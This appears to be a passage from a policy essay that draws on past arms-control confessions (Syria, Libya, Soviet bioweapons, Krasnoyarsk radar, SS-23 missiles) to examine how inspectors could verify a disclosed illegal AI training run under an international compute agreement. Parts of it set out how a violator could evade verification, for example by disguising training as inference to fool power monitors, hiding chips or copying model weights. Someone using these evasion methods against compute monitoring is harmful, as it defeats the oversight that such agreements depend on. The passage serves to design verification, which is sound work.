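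Cooperation continued in the first months after the decision. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs in August. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November, inspectors identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, and Syria said it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Four months is a short period to judge by, though, and Syria still wanted foreign money and an end to the special measures.

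On balance, the Council's choice looks reasonable, because suspending Syria's vote had never put much pressure on it. The same choice would be riskier under a compute agreement if the suspended right was access to advanced chips, because a state could use the chips for the activity that inspectors had not yet ruled out. The agreement's council could restore a state's vote as soon as the state opened its sites, and allow it to buy chips again in stages as inspectors resolved the remaining questions.

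Syria's case also shows a conflict between using disclosures to understand a weapons programme and using them to prosecute people. Inspectors have interviewed former chemical weapons experts to reconstruct the programme, and the OPCW preserves information for United Nations investigators who prepare criminal cases. An expert who tells inspectors everything may therefore be helping a prosecutor. Engineers who had worked on an illegal training run would face the same risk, and those who knew the most would have the most reason to keep quiet. An agreement could bar the use of engineers' statements to inspectors against the engineers themselves, while still allowing prosecution of the officials who ordered the run.

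### Libya's hidden shells

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004, weeks after Muammar Gaddafi's government gave up its nuclear weapons programme. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, more than 3,000 empty bombs and a large stock of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, but left out several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. It then began to destroy what it had declared, under inspection.

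Rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011. On 1 November, less than two weeks after his death, Libya's new authorities told the OPCW that they had found what they believed were chemical weapons. They submitted a formal declaration on 28 November, and inspectors checked the material in January 2012. The OPCW imposed no penalty, and Libya finished destroying its mustard agent and filled munitions two years later with help from the United States, Canada and Germany.

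This was a much clearer self-disclosure than Syria's, since the OPCW had not known about the shells. Inspectors had worked in Libya for seven years without finding them, because they mostly visited sites the government had declared.

Gaddafi's government earned much credit for its openness in 2004 while holding back part of its chemical stockpile. Its motives are unclear, and it gave up far more than it hid. Still, its sincere confession about one programme was poor evidence that it was being honest about another.

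### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no body to verify compliance. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

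Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, the following year. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four sites, where their hosts denied doing any offensive work and kept them away from some equipment.

In early 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the country had not complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. He banned offensive biological weapons work in April, and in May he said publicly that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia then told the United Nations that an offensive programme had existed until March 1992, 17 years after the Convention took effect.

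Two governments had already learned of the programme from a defector before Yeltsin admitted to it, so his admission was not self-disclosure. It still settled a dispute that had lasted since 1979, and his government could have kept denying everything.

On 14 September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement on how to resolve the remaining doubts. The American and British governments could visit any non-military biological site in Russia at any time. They could enter without restriction, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, subject to protection for commercial secrets. After the first visits, Russia could make comparable visits to sites in the other two countries. The statement left military sites to a working group, which would arrange reciprocal visits.

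Western experts visited civilian sites in Russia in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian experts then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the talks had lapsed by the mid-1990s. Foreign inspectors have not entered Russia's main military biological laboratories. The US State Department has assessed in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

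Russia's demand for reciprocity was one reason the arrangement failed. Reciprocity makes sense in routine inspections, where every party has the same duties and none is accused, but these visits were meant to find out whether a programme that Russia had admitted to was over. Visits to an American drug factory could not help answer that. They gave Russian officials grounds for complaints of their own and turned the follow-up to a confession into a negotiation between equals. However, Yeltsin might not have been able to offer any visits without reciprocity, because his military opposed opening its laboratories.

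The admission of the programme brought practical benefits. The United States later paid for civilian research by former weapons scientists, and newly independent Kazakhstan let American contractors help to dismantle a huge anthrax plant on its territory. But these gains came from places that outsiders could enter. They could not enter the military laboratories, where the admission established that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty but gave other states no way to know whether Russia had stopped.

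A compute agreement could specify in advance the inspections that would follow a disclosure, and apply them only to the state that had committed the breach, so that each confession would not require a new bargain. The timing of inspections also matters, because a government is probably most willing to grant access in the first months after it admits a breach, while it still wants something in return. The three powers, however, left the most important sites until later.

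### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1989, Gorbachev's government admitted breaching the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a defence of the whole country.

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called it a violation.

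In September 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen tour the unfinished radar building, and it halted construction the following month. In 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar. On 23 October that year, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had openly violated the treaty, and that the leadership had needed four years to establish the truth about it.

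The Soviet Union confessed six years after the radar was detected, and the confession added little to what the United States already believed about it. The confession was valuable because it ended the argument about what the treaty meant and committed the Soviet Union to a remedy. It also removed an obstacle to a new agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, which American officials had refused to conclude while the radar stood.

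Other states could verify the radar's demolition without trusting the Soviet government, because satellite images would show the demolition of so large a building as clearly as its construction. The radar had never operated, so it had produced nothing that could outlast it. The Soviet Union lost a radar that would have closed a gap in its warning of missile attack, but it kept no hidden advantage. This makes the Krasnoyarsk case easier than the disclosure of an illegal training run, where outsiders cannot see whether a copy of the model survives. The closer parallel is an unfinished data centre that a state has agreed to tear down.

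### SS-23 missiles in eastern Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union agreed to give up the SS-23, although it claimed the missile's range was only 400 kilometres. It had destroyed 239 of them by late 1989.

In March 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s of its own, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria soon acknowledged that they did too. The three countries had 72 of the missiles between them. Added to the 239, these brought the known total to 311, so the treaty's elimination process had missed nearly a quarter of them.

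The Soviet Union argued that it had broken no rule because the treaty covered only Soviet and American missiles, and these had belonged to its allies since before it signed. The United States replied that Soviet negotiators had hidden the transfers during the talks. American officials also suspected that the Soviet Union had kept an arrangement to supply nuclear warheads for the missiles in a war, which would have undermined the claim that they belonged to its allies. In compliance reports in the early 1990s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of bad faith.

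The American complaint is stronger because Soviet negotiators had insisted on a solution for similar missiles owned by a US ally, but had said nothing about those owned by Soviet allies. West Germany owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. After the Soviet Union objected to them during the talks, Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August 1987 to dismantle them once the superpowers had eliminated their own missiles.

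The Soviet legal argument was still serious, because the treaty did not expressly require a party to list missiles it had already given away. If a declaration rule is too narrow, a party can dishonestly stay silent without breaching it. Removing the missiles took years, and Bulgaria destroyed its last ones only in 2002, with American help.

A compute agreement would face this problem from its first day. A state that expected a limit could sell 5,000 chips to a friendly country in the months before its baseline declaration, keep using them over the internet, and truthfully declare that it owned none of them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, states would declare the clusters on their own territory, so the chips would be declared only if the other country had joined too. Drafters could require each party to list large transfers from, say, the two years before the agreement, along with any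 chips abroad that it has a right to use. Leaving out the 5,000 chips would then be a breach whether or not the state had acted in good faith.

### When new leaders confess to old breaches

Most of these disclosures came from leaders who had not taken the original decision.

| Disclosure | Who was responsible for the breach | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's hidden weapons, 2025–26 | Assad's government | The rebels who overthrew it | About 12 years after the false declaration |
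| Libya's shells, 2011 | Gaddafi's government | The rebels who overthrew it | Over 7 years after the false declaration |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1992 | Successive Soviet governments | The president of Russia | 17 years after the treaty took effect |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1989 | Brezhnev's government and its successors | Gorbachev's government | 6 years after detection |
| SS-23 missiles, 1990 | The Soviet Union and its allies | East Germany, after its long-time leader fell | About 2 years after the treaty's signature |

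Romania's nuclear disclosure in 1992 fits the same pattern. Gaddafi's nuclear disclosure in 2003 is the main exception, since he admitted to his own programme. Assad's declaration in 2013 is a partial exception. It shows that a leader under a credible threat of attack may surrender much of what he has, but Assad seems to have kept what he thought he could hide.

Some leaders who disclosed breaches had held office while they were happening. Yeltsin was the Communist Party's chief official in Sverdlovsk when the anthrax escaped. Gorbachev did not order the Krasnoyarsk radar, but his government kept building it for more than two years and defended it for longer. Shevardnadze's admission therefore covered some of his own government's conduct, which makes it more informative about ordinary governments than the Syrian and Libyan cases.

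New leaders have less to lose by confessing, as Romania's did, because the blame falls on their predecessors. In October 2025, the OPCW's Council helped Syria distinguish its new government from Assad's by changing the title of the agenda item on Syria's chemical weapons to refer to the Assad era. New leaders may also need foreign aid or want sanctions lifted, which gives them a reason to confess.

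These other reasons to confess make it hard to tell from the cases whether leniency works. Suppose that staying silent carries an expected loss of 30. The leader who ordered the breach would lose 60 by confessing, through disgrace and possible prosecution, even if the treaty body waived every penalty. A successor would lose only 5. Under a full amnesty, the first leader stays silent and the successor confesses. But the successor would also have confessed with a penalty of up to 25, so the amnesty did not cause the confession. An observer who credited the amnesty would wrongly expect the same offer to work on a government that had to admit its own decision.

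The record also omits any leaders who inherited a breach and kept it secret. A change of leader does not always lead to disclosure. North Korea has had two successions since its false nuclear declaration of 1992, both within the ruling family, and neither was followed by a full account.

A change of leadership can also make a disclosure less complete. The people who ran the programme may have fled, died or destroyed their files, as Syria's new authorities found, so new leaders who are willing to explain a breach may know little about it. In Russia, the problem was instead that officers who had worked in the old programme kept control of the biological laboratories, despite what the president had announced.

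An amnesty for inherited breaches weakens deterrence much less than a general amnesty, since a leader considering an illegal training run gains little from knowing that a successor might be forgiven. The rule would need to exclude successors chosen by the old leader and leave those who ordered the run open to prosecution. With these limits, drafters could write it into a compute agreement at the start, so new governments would not have to depend on an exception like the one the OPCW made for Syria.

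The delays in the table, which range from about two years to 17, limit how much this could achieve. Chemical shells and missiles were still worth destroying after these delays, and hidden chips would be too, if they still worked. But an illegal model may lose most of its value within about a year, so a new government's report would often come too late to take away the violator's advantage.

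## Whether inspectors can confirm a disclosure about chips and training runs

When a firm reports an illegal training run, inspectors need to find out whether the run happened as described, whether the same chips trained anything else, whether the firm or its government has other chips, and what became of the model and the research behind it. Baker and colleagues treat the first three as separate goals of verification. They also argue that a careful violator will cheat wherever inspectors are least likely to notice, so an inspection system is only about as good as its weakest part. Inspectors can learn a lot about the declared chips, but hidden chips are much harder to rule out, and nobody can currently prove that no copies of a model remain.

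*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that the vast majority of the technical verification methods it reviewed would take years of research and development, but that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. States are probably most willing to grant that access soon after a confession, so inspectors may be able to check a disclosed run more thoroughly than an ordinary declaration.

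### Repeating parts of the run

Suppose the firm in the invented case had used 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a run but reported only 1.2 × 10^24, a figure that would look like a counting error.

Developers save copies of a model's weights during training so that they can resume after a fault. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how inspectors could use these copies. The developer would log the weights at intervals, along with the data it used, and inspectors would repeat the training for some of the intervals to see whether they get the same weights.

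*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to stop a developer from preparing only the parts of a training run that inspectors will check. The developer divides the run into short segments. At the end of each pass through the training data, it publishes a hash of its saved states, a short code that would no longer match if the states were altered. A random number generated after the hash is published then determines which segments are checked. Inspectors restore the state at the start of each chosen segment, repeat the training steps and measure how far the result is from the weights that the developer reported. They must allow for some difference, because the same computation can give slightly different results on different chips.

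If a fraction p of the segments is false and inspectors check k of them at random, they find at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

The run in this hypothetical example lasted 10,000 minutes. If the firm had saved the training state every minute and falsified 1% of the segments, rerunning 300 segments chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. Those checks would use 3% of the original compute, or 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which 100 H100s could supply in about ten days.

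That much saved data is unlikely to exist. At a terabyte or more per state, 10,000 states would fill at least ten petabytes. *SciCheck* avoids storing so much by having the developer keep only the segments the draw picks, but someone has to run the draw during training. A firm that hid its run would have only the states it kept for its own use, perhaps one every four hours. Repeating one four-hour segment would use 2.4% of the run's compute, so inspectors could realistically check only a few.

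A dishonest report could also pass the test. If the firm handed over genuine states from only the first 40% of the run, every segment would match, and its claim of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would appear true. To find the other 60%, inspectors would have to check what the chips did the rest of the time.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of the work its chips do and inspectors check the entries. The inspectors then compare the register's total with the chip-hours available, where a chip-hour is one chip for one hour. The table makes this comparison for the firm's 5,000 chips over a 30-day month, assuming the firm reported the run's true size. The figures for its other work are invented.

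| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (5,000 chips × 720 hours) | 3,600,000 |
| Disclosed run | 833,000 |
| Inference for customers | 2,200,000 |
| Maintenance and idle time | 267,000 |
| Unexplained | 300,000 |

At 10^15 FLOP per second, one chip performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The missing 300,000 chip-hours could therefore have supplied about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for a second run just over the cap. If the firm had admitted to only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the gap would have been 800,000 chip-hours.

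The smaller the run that inspectors want to rule out, the more accurate the accounts must be. A run at the 10^24 cap takes 278,000 chip-hours, or 7.7% of the month's total, and decent records should be able to exclude that. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which would need approval under Scher and colleagues' draft, takes only 2,800 chip-hours, or 0.08%. Few operators could account for their chips' time that precisely. An audit that covers a longer period also needs more accurate accounts, because a violator could spread a run over many months. Over a year, a run at the cap would take only 0.6% of the cluster's time.

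Inspectors also have to check that each job needed the hours the firm claimed for it. Suppose they repeat a segment of the disclosed run and find that the firm's chips actually ran at 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. The run would then have taken 694,000 chip-hours, leaving 139,000 of the claimed chip-hours unexplained. Baker and colleagues say that estimating how efficiently a cluster should run a given workload still needs research.

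A gap in a firm's records might come from a crashed job or a lost log. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that inspectors cannot tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was cheating, faulty test software or a random error in a chip. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, but accepting every excuse would give violators less to fear. Cankaya proposes a graduated series of investigations, like the one Baker and colleagues propose, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Drafters could also give a firm that has come forward a few weeks to explain a gap before it loses credit for its disclosure.

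### What power measurements add

Training and inference draw power in different patterns, which gives inspectors evidence that does not depend on the firm's own logs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 to record the chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. When they disguised training as inference in four ways, the software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, although it had not been trained on them. It detected the fourth only 48–88% of the time, but an extra test raised this to at least 98%.

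Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also tested one H200 but used software that was trained only on the declared work and flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 5,000 chips would set off about 570 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run would cause.

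The method also needs, for comparison, a recording that contains only the permitted work. Kimpson found that if this recording included training, the software could later miss hidden training without giving any sign that it was failing. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their software looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, that training produces. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise they tried escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the software still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day.

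In small-scale tests, a developer using the disguise also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. The hypothetical seven-day run would therefore have lasted about 13 to 25 days. These results still need to be tested in a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

Power records are much less useful for measuring how much computation was done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of NVIDIA's older A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, the hidden work was 116% of what the machine could do at full speed with its declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some types of arithmetic faster than others. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting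 inspectors repeat the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

If the 5.9% figure also applied to the firm's H100s, a second run over the cap could still go unnoticed. The chips' peak speed is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, twice the effective speed in the invented case. At that speed, 5.9% of the cluster's monthly capacity is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would therefore do better to use power records to check what kind of work the chips did, and logs and repeated segments to check how much.

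Sensors cannot record activity from before they were installed. If the illegal run took place in a data centre without monitoring, inspectors might have only the electricity company's readings. The method for whole data centres needs at least two readings a second, far more than electricity companies normally keep.

### Looking for other chips

Even if the firm found its missing logs and all 3.6 million chip-hours matched, an undeclared cluster with another 5,000 H100s could have performed 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the same month, 13 times the cap, without changing any figure in the table. An inspector who put the chance of a hidden cluster at 10% before the audit should still put it at 10% afterwards. A firm with a hidden cluster might even keep tidier records than an honest firm, since it would have no need to cheat on its declared chips.

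To look for hidden chips, inspectors would have to start from production and sales records. Suppose these show that the firm bought 11,000 H100s. Inspectors count 5,000 in the cluster used for the illegal run and 5,500 at other declared sites, and find proof that the firm scrapped 200. The 300 chips still unaccounted for could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days.

Scher and Thiergart rate counting the chips in known data centres and matching their identifiers as highly feasible, and think inspectors could be ready to do both in less than a year. They expect chips that can report their own location to take two to four years to develop. Production records are also promising because the industry is concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips use, so inspectors could compare memory sales with the number of chips that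 manufacturers say they produced.

Sales records are less reliable for chips that have changed hands several times or crossed a border illegally. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the chips whose owners are now unknown, but that about a million might remain untraced. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though a very high one.

The buildings are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten set the lower limit for satellite detection at 10,000 H100s, based on a test in which software found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The exact limit is uncertain because the test included so few small sites, but smaller data centres do look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner actively concealed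 the site.

Inspectors may therefore learn more from people. A large cluster needs buyers, electricians and technicians, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple and say they need little preparation, although their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. After a confession, inspectors could question the purchasing staff and the engineers separately, then compare their answers with the sales records.

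A state's disclosure is harder to check than a firm's. Inspectors can compare one firm's purchases with its stock, but a government could have used chips belonging to the army, a university or a friendly company. Inspectors would need to compare sales with stocks across the whole country, and even then they could miss chips that never appeared in its records.

### Why inspectors cannot prove deletion

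Inspectors can check that a particular device no longer holds a model. Typically, they make the device fill its memory with new data and prove that the data are there, which leaves no room for the old contents. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compared several such methods and found that each had a drawback. One could erase the whole memory and had a formal proof of security, but it needed the most computation. A faster one erased only a small part of the memory, and two efficient ones had no proof of security.

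None of these methods can rule out that a file was copied to another device. When inspectors checked South Africa's uranium, any removed material would have left a shortfall in the accounts. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so it creates no shortfall. Even if inspectors wiped every disk at every site they knew about, they couldn't tell whether another copy existed elsewhere.

Records of the data leaving a data centre would provide better evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash everything passing between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could later pick a hash at random and ask the firm to submit the data behind it for checking. The design builds on earlier proposals, including the "digital perimeters" in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's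 *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would detect false records with 96% confidence if 0.1% of records were false. The transfer of a stolen model could make up a much smaller share. They describe 100 gigabits per second as a typical speed for a data centre's outside connection. At full capacity, such a connection carries about 32 petabytes a month, so a one-terabyte model would account for 0.003% of the traffic. If all records were the same size, 3,200 checks would have about a 9% chance of finding it. Inspectors would need about 97,000 checks for a 95% chance, which may be practical if computers do the checking.

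Nobody has built the device yet, although its designers think a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration version in a few months. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying out disks. If the firm installed the device only after disclosing its run, the records would not include any copy the firm had already sent elsewhere.

The firm would keep some of the benefits of the illegal run even if it had deleted every copy of the model. Suppose it tried 20 training methods on a small scale and used the illegal run to find out whether the best one worked on a large model. Its researchers could use that method in their next lawful run without repeating the experiment. The firm could also have used the illegal model to write training data for a smaller one, which might then have some of the larger model's abilities.

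*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses measures that could limit these benefits. Inspectors could review the code of large training runs for new methods, and an agreement could restrict training on AI-generated data. But a well-chosen setting can look ordinary in code, and the paper acknowledges that it is hard to define which improvements in data would be restricted.

### Choosing a remedy

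No remedy removes everything that a violator may have gained.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What inspectors can confirm | What the violator may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using the model | Prevents further gains at monitored sites | That monitored chips do not run it | Weights and research results |
| Store it under supervision | Preserves evidence and controls one copy | The security of that copy | Other copies and research results |
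| Delete the weights | Removes the copies at known sites | Erasure of each known device | Other copies and research results |
| Give up chips | Reduces the power to train or run models | The number of chips surrendered | Weights, research results and hidden chips |
| Accept a lower limit on future training | Offsets some of the gain | Compliance on declared chips | Weights and research results |
| Accept more monitoring | Makes another breach easier to detect | That the equipment is working | Everything it gained from the breach |

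A firm that discloses a training run should first stop using the model and let inspectors seal the files. Inspectors need the weights and saved states to check how large the run was, and they may also want to test what the model can do. If the firm deleted everything on the day it confessed, it would destroy the best evidence that it had told the truth. The agreement's governing body could decide on deletion after the inspectors had finished.

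Supervised storage might also become permanent, for instance if the model was valuable for medical research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a facility that runs models while protecting their weights from theft. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses one-way data connections. RAND thinks builders could use proven technology, but users would have to accept fixed software and limited connections to the outside world. Such a facility could prevent new leaks but could not retrieve a copy the firm had made earlier.

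Giving up chips is the easiest remedy to verify, and it hurts the violator whether or not a copy of the model survives. But it would be a harsh response to an accident. The firm's 5,000 H100s would have cost about $156 million at 2025 prices, and the firm used them mostly for lawful work. An agreement could instead require some of the chips to be kept in sealed storage and returned after several years of inspections that find no violations.

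Scher and colleagues' draft limits the size of each run but not a firm's yearly total, so there is no annual allowance to reduce. Drafters could instead lower the violator's cap. The firm exceeded the limit by 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If its cap were halved from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, four full-sized runs under the lower cap would offset the excess. Even then, the illegal model might be more useful to the firm than four smaller lawful ones.

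Scher and Thiergart discuss a restriction that could let the firm keep its chips for inference. Engineers would divide the cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text for customers but not the large volume of data that chips exchange during efficient training. Inspectors could check the wiring and install cameras without having to see any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this restriction one of the most promising options if governments need verification soon, although it could prevent services that handle images or video.

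The restriction would stop a large run from using the whole cluster, but a single group of chips could still train a model. At the speed in the invented case, 128 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days and 10^22 FLOP in less than a day. Inspectors would therefore need to combine the restriction with compute accounting or power probes.

After a deliberate breach, it is safest to assume that a copy of the model survived. Deletion is still worthwhile because it makes the model harder to use openly, but it should not fully restore the firm's good standing. The governing body should rely mainly on measures that inspectors can verify, such as fewer chips, a lower compute cap and closer monitoring. It could keep these in place until lawful models catch up with the illegal one. A team that made an honest mistake would deserve milder terms, but inspectors would still need to secure its model.

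### The cost in secrecy

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between confirming compliance and exposing secrets depends on what inspectors examine. Counting chips reveals relatively little. Baker and colleagues consider lists of chips much less sensitive than records of their use, which can include a developer's weights, data and code. Scher and Thiergart think governments might one day guard this information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

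In the invented case, inspectors would have to account for 2.2 million chip-hours of customers' work to check that the chips used for the illegal run did no other training. Some of those customers might be hospitals, banks or government agencies, and none of them had broken the rules. Their work is more sensitive than the illegal run, because the firm has already admitted to the run and may lose the model anyway.

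Inspectors could limit the intrusion by starting with chip counts, job times and power records. They would ask for the content of customers' jobs only if these did not match. The 300,000 missing chip-hours would justify a closer look at the jobs around the gap but not at every customer's data. This approach would be somewhat less accurate, because inspectors could miss a false entry that fitted the power record.

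Inspectors could also repeat computations in a data centre that both sides trusted to reveal only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve, because each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the equipment. Cankaya's design tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. Inspectors would receive only hashes while the work was running, and the firm would keep the underlying data. The firm would later put a random sample of it into a sealed test system on its own site, which would give inspectors an answer in a format both sides had agreed beforehand. Several independent devices would perform the same checks, so a fault or hidden weakness in one would show up as a disagreement between them.

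Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. For the firm's cluster, those limits would be about $16 million and $1.6 million. The design is still a draft, and its real cost is unknown.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could in principle solve the problem more neatly, because they let a firm prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data behind it. But MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* reports that such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold slowdown would make a one-hour computation take about six weeks.

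The article suggests a faster alternative, secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a computer that run approved code and keep its data private. Using them requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and rival governments may not. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

Until these systems exist, inspectors will have to see sensitive material to check a disclosure thoroughly. An agreement could withhold the code and data from other governments, and let the disclosing state reject individual inspectors and keep their notes on the site. Rivals would then have to trust inspectors whose evidence they could not examine. They would accept this more easily for a firm's accidental overrun than for a secret government programme, because in the second case they would have more reason to suspect that the state was still hiding something.
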